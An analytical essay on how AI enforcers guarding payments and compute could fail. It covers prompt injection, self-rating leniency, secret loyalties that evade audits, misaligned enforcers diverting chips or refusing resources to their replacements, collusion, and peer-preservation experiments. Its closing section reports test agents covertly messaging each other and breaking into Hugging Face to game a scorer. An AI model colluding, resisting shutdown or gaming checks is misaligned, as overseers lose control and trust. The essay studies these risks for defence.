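If the cloud provider's enforcer approves Larkfield's order for a thousand servers without having made a deal with the agent behind the company, it may have misjudged the order in good faith or believed a forged document. (Collusion is a separate problem.) Someone with authority over the enforcer may have arranged for certain customers to get through. Or the enforcer may have goals of its own that the approval serves. The provider's files would show the same approval in all four cases, so an investigator would need other evidence to tell them apart.

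### Honest error

Even an honest enforcer will allow some orders it should block and block some it should allow. Its owner can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, by changing how suspicious an order must be before the enforcer reacts. If this threshold is badly chosen, the check can be worthless while still appearing to work.

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had a rule like this. In August 2020 it added payments through Zelle, a person-to-person payment service, to two of its existing alert rules. According to the Department of Justice's (2024) charging document against the bank's parent company, the rules raised an alert when a personal customer deposited more than $10,000 or transferred more than $9,000 within five days. But personal customers could move only $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days, so a launderer would have had to use nearly all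 of that limit in five days to trigger even the lower threshold. In July 2021, executives told the bank's federal regulator that these rules were monitoring Zelle, which was literally true.

An agent can exploit an AI enforcer's mistakes more easily than a human inspector's. Human inspectors have different blind spots, and each one's performance varies from day to day, whereas a single AI model tends to repeat its mistakes. If an enforcer misses 2 percent of forbidden orders at random, an agent that places 50 of them gets about one through and has the other 49 refused. If the missed orders all share some feature, an agent that has learned what it is can get all 50 through.

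An enforcer making honest mistakes will usually turn away some hospitals and let in some front companies, without favoring anyone in particular. But once an agent has found a blind spot in the enforcer, the serious mistakes all benefit one customer, which from outside looks the same as corruption.

### Leniency toward its own work

AI models are bad at spotting flaws in their own work. This matters to a denial regime whenever an enforcer reviews its own earlier decisions, for example when it decides whether Larkfield should keep an account that the enforcer approved last month.

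In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In most of the tests, a model fixed a software bug or took an action with a tool such as email, then rated the result for correctness or risk on a ten-point scale. The researchers compared ratings given in a new conversation, where a user presented the action (the baseline), with ratings given in the same reply as the action or in a later reply in the same conversation.

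For the bug fixes, the researchers could compare the ratings with automated test results. They used a standard measure, AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, but fell to 0.92 when it rated its own fixes in a later reply and to 0.89 when it rated them in the same reply. This means it ranked about 8 or 11 pairs in 100 the wrong way round, up from about 1. Ratings rose most for the broken fixes, the ones a monitor is supposed to catch.

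Some of the other effects were larger. In one test, monitors became five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times less common. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help.

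Stating who had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point. The effect depended on whether the model saw the action among its own earlier replies. An owner can therefore avoid most of the problem by showing the enforcer each case in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple and that the effect might differ in long, realistic work.

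An owner could easily miss the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's fixes in the two lenient formats, because the fixes were not its own. A bank that tested its enforcer on other people's decisions would see a good score. It would then rely on the enforcer to review decisions the enforcer itself had made, and the enforcer might be much worse at that.

A related bias could help an agent that runs on the same model as the enforcer or writes like it. *UDA* (2025) used various large models to judge pairs of answers, including some the judges had written themselves. Compared with other judges' ratings of the same answers, the models' bias toward their own ranged from −38 to +90 percent on Arena Hard, a common set of test prompts, and from −21 to +56 percent on a second dataset. The negative figures mean that some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did.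 Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work by Spiliopoulou and others, who found that models also favor the output of related models.

Such figures can mislead, because the answers a model prefers as its own may actually be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier experiment that asked a model to judge whether its own text was better than another model's. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to solve the problem by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments", a proxy for the answers' real quality. *UDA* relies on other judges instead, but they could share the same biases.

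In these experiments, models judged which answer was better, not whether a customer was a front. Familiar prose might also make Larkfield's business plan look more honest, but that is a guess.

### False records and planted text

An enforcer that reasons correctly can still reach the wrong answer if its evidence is false. Between 2018 and 2021, Da Ying Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through TD Bank, mostly by depositing cash into accounts in other people's names. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 and name the person who makes them. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, found that TD Bank had failed to identify Sze in more than 500 of these reports, which covered over $400 million. Even a well-designed program would have missed all of those reports if it searched for his name.

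If the enforcer is a language model, someone can influence it by planting a sentence in a document it examines, such as a contract or a shipping note. This is possible because the model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text. Researchers call this prompt injection. Khullar and colleagues used it to produce some of their test cases by adding comments to software files. The comments were written to look as if they came from the software's maintainers, and they encouraged the models to write insecure code. The researchers kept only the cases in which a model complied, so their results do not show how often prompt injection succeeds.

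A good forgery leaves a complete, consistent file, so somebody has to compare it with an outside record to expose it, such as a company register or a count of the servers in a building. Planted text may be easier to find afterwards if the provider keeps the original document, which still contains the misleading sentence. The enforcer's stated reasons might also fit poorly with the rest of the evidence. Neither attack changes the enforcer itself, so it may judge the next order correctly, and a test the following week might find nothing wrong.

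### Corruption by the people in charge

People can also change an enforcer's goals. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems among those who might tamper with an AI model. States have money and skilled hackers, and insiders already have access to the computers and data used for training.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, focuses mainly on the risk from executives of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. It argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy, because the group would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants. It identifies three sources of this risk, which it calls singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access. All three could also arise in a system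 that controls payments or chips.

Someone who corrupts an enforcer probably wants money or power and may have no interest in helping an untrusted agent, but the corruption could help one anyway. An executive may want to keep a profitable AI system running after the regime has cut it off, and may believe the system is safe. An agent could also offer to pay to use an exemption created for another purpose. Forethought considers a similar possibility, in which coup leaders might use AI systems that secretly have their own goals, and succeed for a while until those systems take power themselves.

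#### Singular loyalty

An AI workforce has a singular loyalty if it obeys one person or a small group. This can happen openly and for respectable reasons. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first when they conflict. A government could make the same mistake with its AI payment enforcers. If the finance minister then told them to stop examining one company, they might comply, even if the order was illegal. A minister who also controlled chip permits could have the AIs refuse permits to all of that company's rivals.

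Staff in a human compliance department can resist such an order by refusing, working slowly or talking to a reporter. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces officials, nobody will be left to do this. It adds that AI companies are badly placed to police how governments use their products, partly because the contracts often forbid them to retain any data.

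Outsiders can at least discover an open loyalty. The rule that the enforcer obeys the minister would be in its design documents, and the minister's order might be in a log. A court or legislature could check both if it had access to them and technical staff who could understand them.

#### Secret loyalty

A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its owner while advancing the interests of someone else, known in the literature as the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines such a loyalty as one that nobody has disclosed to the system's operators, auditors or users. In a chip-licensing authority, a secretly loyal enforcer might consistently refuse smugglers but still renew every permit for companies connected to its principal.

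*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes these loyalties by when they operate and what they make the model do. In the simplest form, the model responds to a fixed signal, such as a password, with a fixed action. In the most general form, it looks for opportunities to help its principal in every case and uses its own judgment about how to do so. The simple form would be enough to get one company's orders past a bank, while the general form could also help with problems the principal had not foreseen.

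In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a narrow secret loyalty to see whether auditors could find it. They trained small open models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views of a certain kind. Under the right conditions, the models did this about 70 percent of the time. With a different politician, they did it at most once in 100 conversations.

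The auditors could talk to the models but could not look inside them. None of five standard methods exposed the loyalty unless the auditor knew who the politician was. Telling the auditor what kind of user triggered the behavior did not help. Even when the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result for any method on any model was 17 percent. Using another AI model to read the training data worked better, though it became less precise when the suspicious examples were a smaller share of the data. A bank that rents its enforcer from an AI company would normally have no access to that data.

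Lamerton and Roger's models are a long way from a payment enforcer that can plan on someone's behalf. Forethought said in 2025 that it would still be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because the work required so many people. It expects this to become easier once AI systems do most AI research, because an executive could then give them the job. Loyal systems could also build the loyalty into the models that replace them.

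Because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, testers can list the likely candidates and check whether the model treats them differently from similar people or companies. This test would work better for payments than for many other uses of a model, since the beneficiary eventually has to receive something.

Without such a comparison, outsiders would see an enforcer with good results and an occasional false pass that looks like an honest error. Even if they found that the enforcer favored someone, they might not learn why. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The *Research Agenda* reports that xAI said this was unintended and resulted from what the model knew about its own origins.

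#### Exclusive access and dependence on one supplier

Forethought's third concern is that only a few people will have access to the most capable AI. They could use it to plan, to hack, or to give other systems loyalties that nobody else can detect. The company that makes the enforcer may be in this position. It can keep a stronger model for itself and knows the enforcer's weaknesses better than the customer does. Its executives could test a questionable order on a private copy of the enforcer before submitting it to the deployed one.

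Dependence on a single supplier makes this worse. Forethought notes that if one AI developer is far ahead, it may become both the main supplier of military AI and the only organization with the expertise to check it. The same could happen with payments. If every bank bought its enforcer from one company, an undisclosed preference in that company's model would affect enforcement at all of them, and the banks would have to ask the company itself whether anything was wrong.

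A government with several AI suppliers may still lack a neutral inspector. In August 2025, the US government signed purchasing agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* says that only executive branch agencies can check such models for secret loyalties. But the executive branch also has great leverage over the companies, and its leaders have a motive to obtain models loyal to them. The foundation therefore wants an evaluator outside the executive branch.

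There can be good reasons to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic gave critical organizations early access to its Claude Mythos model so that they could strengthen their defenses against hacking. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a useful precedent but notes that a few private individuals decided who could prepare. The companies that supply AI enforcers would face similar decisions about who may examine their strongest models.

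Exclusive access might leave no trace in an enforcer's decisions. Outsiders could see that the supplier had little competition and that nobody else had been able to repeat its tests. This would give them reason to distrust the arrangement, but they could not tell from it whether anyone had abused the access.

### How TD Bank neglected its monitor

An owner can also make an enforcer fail by underfunding it. TD Bank did this for over a decade to its anti-money-laundering program, in which ordinary software raised alerts for staff to review. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate program and to launder money, and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion in penalties.

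The bank began limiting what its system examined as early as 2008. After about 2011, the system excluded all domestic ACH payments (the electronic transfers that Americans use for wages and bills), most checks, and transfers between accounts at the bank. The Department of Justice calculated that 92 percent of the bank's transactions went through without automated monitoring from January 1, 2018 to April 12, 2024. There were over 14.6 billion of these transactions, worth more than $18.3 trillion, or 74 percent of the total value. Many were low-risk, but the bank had no systematic way of knowing which ones deserved attention.

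Cost was a main reason. Senior executives expected each department's budget to stay flat from year to year. The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering program in 2021 than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26 percent. Because every alert cost money to review, almost all of the few changes the bank made to its rules reduced the number of alerts. From at least 2014 to late 2022, it added no rules and removed at least nine. Employees proposed monitoring ACH payments after a risk assessment in 2012, and again in 2019 and 2020, without success.

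*TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), a Justice Department announcement republished by the IRS, says that parts of the bank's anti-money-laundering program "appeared adequate on paper". Regulators saw some of the problems, and they fined the bank $37.5 million in 2013 and criticized its technology in 2018. But executives told them in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the bank was developing new rules for high-risk customers, and it never put those rules into use.

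Sze tried to launder money through numerous banks and moved most of it through TD Bank because its policies were by far the most permissive. An untrusted agent could look for a lax enforcer in the same way, and could apply to many more banks at once.

From 2018 through 2021, TD Bank took nearly four months on average to close an account after deciding to do so. Customers moved another $5.16 billion through accounts that the bank had already decided to close. A delay that long would give Larkfield enough time, since it needs its account for only 30 days.

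Replacing the staff with AI might have prevented some of this. Five employees took bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account to help one laundering network, and an AI enforcer could not be bribed that way. AI could also review alerts more cheaply, so the bank would have had less reason to suppress them. But the bank would still have had a reason to avoid annoying its customers. It dropped proposed changes to its account rules partly because of their effect on the "customer experience".

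The bank would also have lost the people who kept asking for improvements. Some of their colleagues joked in internal messages that the bank was an easy target, and prosecutors later used those messages in the case. An owner with AI enforcers could have the same gaps and no employees who knew about them.

### The enforcer's own goals

A misaligned enforcer has goals that neither its makers nor its owner intended. These goals may be mundane. If training rewards an enforcer for quick decisions and few complaints, it may learn to approve doubtful orders, because refusals cause delays and annoy customers. It would then behave much like TD Bank's neglected software, even if its owner had paid for a good enforcer.

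An enforcer that sought resources for itself would be more dangerous, because it would already control where money and chips go. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) urges organizations that use AI in high-stakes work to treat the models as potential insider threats, a term normally used for employees who misuse their access. The memo is mainly about government agencies and classified networks, but the same concern applies to an enforcer at a data center, which could use the servers without breaking in.

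An enforcer that could disguise an agent's work as maintenance could also disguise its own. If it listed 1 percent of 100,000 chips as under repair, it could keep 1,000 for itself. In 240 days they would provide 5.76 million chip-hours, as many as Larkfield's entire rental. The operator would see a slightly high repair rate. The electricity meter might show that these chips were drawing power, but only if somebody measured them separately.

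The enforcer could also misuse refusals. It might deny computing power to the people developing its replacement and cite a rule as an excuse. A regime that counted only leaks would record this as strict enforcement.

It is hard to say how likely such behavior is. In a staged scenario by Lynch and others, an AI assistant faces replacement and has the chance to send confidential documents to outsiders. Models sometimes sent them, which is evidence that a model can misuse access it already has, at least in a test designed to tempt it. Secretly diverting chips for months would require much more planning and consistency.

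Penalties may not deter an AI system as they deter people. *AI Integrity* lists criminal prosecution for a human insider, and retraining, modification or decommissioning for a misaligned AI. An enforcer that expected its owner to replace it soon anyway might have little to lose by misbehaving now. One that expected to stay in use and receive more authority later would have a reason to do its job well in the meantime, and would look like a good enforcer from outside.

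### What people can infer from a clean record

An enforcer's clean record means only that nobody has found a serious false pass or a diversion. TD Bank's software raised no alarms about ACH payments after 2011 because it did not check them. How reassuring a clean record is therefore depends on what share of transactions the enforcer checked and whether somebody else would have noticed a mistake.

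A deliberate test provides better evidence. If supervisors plant *n* forbidden orders and the enforcer catches all of them, they can be 95 percent confident that its rate of false passes *p* on such orders is below the value that solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

With 300 planted orders, *p* is about 1 percent. This is useful evidence about honest error if the planted orders resemble what an agent would really send. The supervisors have to invent those orders, so the result is little evidence about strategies they could not have thought of.

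The same test is much weaker against a narrow loyalty. If an enforcer misbehaves on only one order in 100,000, and the supervisors' 300 orders are a random sample, there is about a 99.7 percent chance that none of them will trigger the misbehavior. Testing ten times as many orders would lower that chance only to 97 percent. The supervisors would do better to guess who the principal might be.

A clean record can even make corruption more likely. Imagine that people initially see a 10 percent chance that an enforcer is corrupt. An honest one has a 60 percent chance of getting through a year without anyone finding a serious mistake. A corrupt one has a 90 percent chance, because it can alter its own logs. After a clean year, the probability of corruption is

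(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14 percent.

If the corrupt enforcer were bad at hiding its misconduct, with only a 10 percent chance of a clean year, the same calculation would give about 2 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why interpreting the record requires some idea of how well a corrupt enforcer could hide.

Independent records are more reliable evidence, but only of what they measure. If a monthly count shows no servers missing, the enforcer has probably not let anyone remove servers, whatever its goals.

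An enforcer's leniency toward its own actions is also not decisive evidence of scheming. Khullar and colleagues point out that a model can be lenient in this way without any plan to deceive. An owner can take the enforcer out of service before finding out why it was lenient.

An enforcer's past behavior is a poor guide to how it will behave when much more is at stake. A secretly loyal enforcer may not yet have received an order from its principal. A misaligned one may not yet have had an opportunity large enough to be worth the risk. Ten years of correct decisions about thousand-server rentals would be good evidence that an enforcer could handle another such rental, but weak evidence about what it would do if it controlled the permits for every chip in the country.

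## Collusion between enforcers and the agents they police

Suppose the cloud provider's enforcer has worked out that Larkfield is a front and is about to refuse its order. The agent behind Larkfield can still get its servers if it makes approval worth more to the enforcer than refusal. If the enforcer then approves an order it knows comes from a front, it is colluding with the agent it polices. Enforcers can also collude with each other, for example if those at the bank and the data center agree to let the same customers through.

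The enforcer has already reached the right answer here, so the regime has to make sure it acts on that answer. Better evidence or a smarter enforcer would not help.

### The price of an honest report

Economists have studied the same problem in human organizations. In a 1986 paper, Jean Tirole described an organization in which a supervisor watches a worker for the owner. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker would pay to hide. The owner can prevent a bribe by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker could pay for silence. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort later extended this theory, partly to cases where the colluding parties keep secrets from each other, which makes it harder for them to agree on a bribe.

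A simple version of the model fits a denial regime. Suppose the agent gains *T* from a false pass, so it would pay up to *T* to get one. Some of the payment is wasted, perhaps because the enforcer has to hide it, and only a fraction *k* reaches the enforcer. If the enforcer earns *s* for an honest report, honesty pays when

*s* ≥ *kT*.

With *T* = 100 and *k* = 0.5, the regime has to pay the enforcer at least 50 for reporting Larkfield.

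A second check makes honesty cheaper. If it catches collusion with probability *p* and the enforcer then suffers a penalty *P*, honesty pays when

*s* + *pP* ≥ *kT*.

With *p* = 0.2 and *P* = 150, the expected penalty is 30, so the reward can fall from 50 to 20. This assumes an enforcer caught by the second check keeps its bribe. If it also lost the bribe, a reward of 10 would be enough.

A fixed penalty works much better against small deals than against large ones. With the same second check, an agent that stood to gain 60 could offer the enforcer only 30, so the threat of the penalty would be enough without any reward. An agent that stood to gain 10,000 could offer 5,000. Even if the second check caught every case, the regime would still have to pay the enforcer 4,850 to stay honest. A thousand servers for a month might be a small deal, but the purchase that finally lets an agent run its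 own supply chain would be a large one. The enforcer judging that purchase faces the largest temptation, and the regime may have no reward or penalty big enough to match it.

Rewarding an enforcer for every front company it reports also gives it a reason to report legitimate organizations, such as hospitals. Tirole assumed that the supervisor could hide evidence but not invent it. An AI enforcer that writes its own logs may be able to do both. The regime should therefore reward only reports that someone else can confirm. In Larkfield's case, an investigator could check the report by asking the director when he last met his employer.

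### What an AI enforcer might accept instead of money

TD Bank employees who helped launderers took as little as $50 per account. An AI enforcer has no use for $50 unless the money serves its goals. If it wants computing power, Larkfield could rent the thousand servers and let the enforcer use fifty of them. That would be an ordinary side payment, and *k* might be high because the enforcer could use the servers in place.

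An enforcer that shares the agent's goals needs no payment to collude. It gains directly from the false pass, so *k* is in effect 1, and with the same second check the reward for honesty would have to be 70 instead of 20. Even that figure is optimistic, because the regime would have very little to bargain with if the enforcer cared only about the common goal. Such an enforcer would mind losing its post only because it could no longer help, and it would value a reward only if the reward served that goal.

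The agent could also promise the enforcer a share of whatever power it gains later. Suppose the promised share is worth 1,000, and the enforcer thinks the agent has a 10 percent chance of succeeding and a 50 percent chance of keeping its word. The promise is then worth

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50,

as much as the bribe in the first example. No court enforces corrupt bargains, so human conspirators have to worry about betrayal, although Tirole's model assumed that they would keep their agreements. Whether AI systems could trust each other's promises is one of the main points in the dispute described below.

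People can make promises too. Carlsmith uses the term "rewarding cooperation" for improving what an AI system gets if it behaves well. In this model, that means raising *s*.

Finally, an enforcer might protect another AI system out of sympathy, because the two are similar or have worked well together, even if it gets nothing in return. Researchers have more direct experimental evidence for something like this than for the other two motives, though it sounds the least likely of the three.

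### Would capable systems collude?

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent systems that nobody trusts individually. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts the argument and describes an arrangement in which some AI systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan, specialized systems carry out its steps, and other systems monitor the work and report to people.

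Drexler thinks it is a mistake to picture AI as a single group facing humanity. Collusion is easy among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and all know that these conditions hold. Designers can reverse each condition and, he points out, often have other reasons to do so. For example, a team that wants reliable answers would use several different systems and ask independent critics to look for flaws in the results.

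His argument is about systems that answer questions. An enforcer has a different job, and Larkfield's rental meets his conditions only in part:

| Drexler's conditions that disrupt collusion | Larkfield's rental |
|---|---|
| Many systems would have to take part | Two are enough, one at a bank and one at a cloud provider |
| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Both must approve, but the agent can try other banks and providers |
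| The systems have different histories and opposing objectives | Depends on who supplies the enforcers |
| Information flows only through narrow channels | The enforcer has to read documents that the customer wrote |
| Each decision stands alone, and others can observe little of it | The customer can return every month and learns each result |
| The systems lack shared knowledge of their situation | Both can read the published rules |

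The second row matters most. Suppose each of five enforcers has a 10 percent chance of being willing to collude, independently of the others. If the agent needs all five to approve, its chance of success is 1 in 100,000. If it needs only one, its chance is about 41 percent. Adding enforcers therefore makes successful collusion less likely when each can block the order, but more likely when the agent can choose among them.

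A regime could still adopt some of Drexler's design by using a fixed model that judges each order in a new conversation, with no memory of earlier ones. This would also avoid the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found models show toward their own decisions. Such an enforcer would be harder to corrupt but worse at its job, since a bank recognizes money laundering partly from a customer's history.

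#### MIRI's reply

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, think such arrangements would fail. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, responds to the proposal in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* The piece describes a few children who nominally govern a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths begin in rival factions, and the children reward anyone who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the money for themselves, because the children can pay the reward, *s* in the model, only while they control it.

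MIRI adds that the pressure to collude would peak when untrusted systems were helping people build a superintelligence loyal to humans. The systems would search especially hard for ways to collude because they would know that its completion would permanently end their own chances of power. A denial regime would create similar pressure if its enforcers were about to help people close the last gap through which any untrusted system could get resources.

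*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the same website, explains how the systems might trust each other. They might be able to inspect each other's minds to check whether a promise was sincere. If that was too difficult, they could redesign themselves to be easier to verify, or jointly supervise the building of a third system to represent both. People could not join such a deal, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. If MIRI is right, AI systems would lack the friction that Laffont and Martimort studied, and a promised share of later power would be nearly as good as an immediate payment.

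The systems could collude without having the same goals. If each expects to lose everything while people remain in control, both may prefer a deal that gives each half. They would refuse only if their goals were almost exactly opposed, or if one expected the other to take everything afterwards. Respecting each other's property would not oblige them to respect anyone else's. MIRI's example is that nobody regards a man as a thief for taking eggs from the hens in his barn.

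MIRI presents this as a prediction that could be wrong, and says it is hard to predict whether there will be several comparable superintelligences. The argument also assumes that the systems are agents with long-term goals. Drexler would avoid building such agents and divide the work among specialized systems. That may be especially difficult for enforcers. A system that looks for shell companies has to consider who might be lying to it and why, so it needs a broader understanding of other minds than a system that checks the design of a bridge.

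#### Two rival systems in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows how this might happen between governments. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each depend on a superintelligent system that secretly has its own goals. The two governments are close to war and let their systems negotiate a treaty. The systems design a successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to enforce the treaty for both countries, and factories on each side begin making tamper-evident chips that can run only Consensus-1.

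Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the two AI systems' goals that includes neither government's interests, although each government thinks the other's system is keeping its own honest. Once Consensus-1 controls enough robots and factories, it kills nearly everyone.

The story shows a weakness in a denial regime that depends on rivalry, though as fiction it is not evidence that such systems would collude. Chinese and American enforcers might have strong reason to expose each other's false passes while they serve their governments. If neither system serves its government, the rivalry between the governments no longer provides a second check, and *p* could be close to zero while both governments believe it is high. The chip locks would make this worse, because they would enforce whatever the two systems had agreed.

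#### Carlsmith's intermediate position

Carlsmith considers collusion a serious risk but not an inevitable one. He lists measures that might prevent it among weaker untrusted systems. One, from a 2024 discussion by Buck Shlegeris, is to show an overseer realistic examples of bad behavior and check that it flags them. With enough such measures, a superintelligence might have to succeed at colluding with its overseers on the first attempt, without communicating, and in a way that other AI systems assigned to look for such plans had missed.

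He still calls relying on untrusted overseers of a superintelligence "an extremely dicey game". A superintelligence might also have superhuman ways to collude with its overseers, and people would need superhuman help to stop those too. If none of that help is trusted, he would not be surprised if the measures failed.

Drexler seems to show that collusion depends on conditions designers can influence, and a regime could use his list today for enforcers that check ordinary orders. But his argument seems much less reassuring about an agent far more capable than the designers, since they might not know which channels of communication they had left open.

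### Covert coordination in the laboratory

Most experiments on collusion have studied competitors, and very few have involved an overseer. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2020 simulation by Calvano and others in which simple learning programs set prices for competing firms. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude. This shows that coordination can arise without an agreement, but it is weak evidence about whether an enforcer would knowingly pass a forbidden order.

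Language models can also exchange hidden information in ordinary-looking language, as they did in experiments by Motwani and others that Idowu and colleagues cite. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) infers from this that a monitor that reads only the conversation can, in principle, always be fooled. A provider therefore could not rule out collusion between its enforcer and Larkfield by reading their correspondence.

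In many experiments, researchers tell the models to collude, which leaves open whether the models would do so by choice. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing this by offering agents built on twelve language models secret tools for colluding against other players. Agents sometimes acknowledged that a tool was unfair and accepted it anyway. Whether they accepted depended on their objective and on how the researchers described the offer. An agent that refused a tool described as unfair might accept the same tool without that description.

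These agents were competitors who stood to gain from the game, so the results show voluntary collusion but not collusion by overseers. They still suggest that supervisors testing an enforcer would need to include bribes that look like routine commercial arrangements. If every offer is labeled as a bribe, the test may show only that the enforcer recognizes the label.

Some researchers hope to detect collusion with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* found a flaw in earlier tests of two such probes. Every colluding agent in the tests had been told to collude, and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. The paper added agents that refused the same instruction, and found that the probes mostly detected the instruction rather than the decision to collude.

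The researchers then gave all the agents the same prompt and let each one choose whether to join. Probes trained on those choices could still identify colluders, even from messages the colluders wrote before saying anything suspicious in public. This is encouraging for a regime that can look inside its enforcers. But an enforcer bribed by a real agent would not have been told to collude by a researcher, so a probe's good score on the older tests, which relied on such instructions, is almost no evidence that it would catch that enforcer.

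### Models that protected other models

The experiments that come closest to collusion by an overseer study "peer-preservation", the tendency of some models to resist another model's shutdown. Potter and others reported it in 2026 after testing eight leading models. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes their design and repeats part of it with five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

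In these experiments, a "critic" model evaluates another AI agent or manages the server that holds the agent's weights. In one task, the critic grades the agent on a year of financial data. The data show consistent losses, so an honest critic would give a C, which means the agent will be shut down. In other tasks, the critic can change a shutdown setting or, against its own instructions, move the agent's weights to a safe server.

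The researchers also gave the critic a record of its past work with the agent, summarized as a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one. Critics favored the agents they evaluated at all three scores, and more strongly when the relationship had been good.

The replication ran each combination of model, task and relationship 50 times, according to its main text (an appendix gives 100). It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, their results also differed from those they had published. The evidence that the effect exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

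Some of the models apparently knew they were breaking their instructions. The replication used another model to classify Kimi K2.5's reasoning in the runs where it did so. In 99 percent of them, Kimi had noticed the conflict and given a reason for going ahead. If that classification is right, these critics meet the definition of collusion used here, because they knowingly helped the agent they were supposed to judge, which did not have to offer anything or even ask.

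The replication found evidence against loyalty among AI systems as the explanation. When the researchers replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, the four models they tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI agent. The results may instead reflect something like reluctance to harm a colleague. An enforcer in a denial regime might therefore treat Larkfield leniently because it had been a pleasant customer for years, even without knowing that an AI agent was behind it.

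Training may change how the tendency appears without removing it. The replication compared three stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. The summed rate of four kinds of misbehavior barely changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. But the rate of moving weights against instructions fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0. This result comes from one model, but if it held for enforcers, a test for only one kind of disloyalty could show an improvement that had not happened.

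Another experiment, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, gave four models decisions about shutdown. When a model evaluated itself, adding information about a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1 percent to 43 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2 percent to 83 percent. Those figures don't show an overseer protecting another model, but the researchers also found peer-preservation as a separate behavior. Some models complied fully, while others refused the task or overrode the decision. In the experiments by Potter and others, Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also sometimes refused, saying that shutting down a peer was unethical. An enforcer that openly refuses has not deceived anyone, but its owner still has to find another one.

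*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models cared mainly about other models in their own family, such as those from the same developer. It cites earlier work by Betley and others in which Claude models favored their developer, Anthropic, often without mentioning it in their reasoning. The study did not establish how far this regard enables collusion. Khullar and colleagues think the leniency they found probably has different causes from deliberate collusion.

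All of these experiments put a model in a short, staged situation, and in most of them the other system faced shutdown. Refusing to rent servers to Larkfield would only stop it from growing, and nobody seems to have tested whether models show the same sympathy in that case.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The largest known case of coordination among AI agents happened by accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident, based on six days that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI.

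ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages, although they were supposed to work in isolation. Between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

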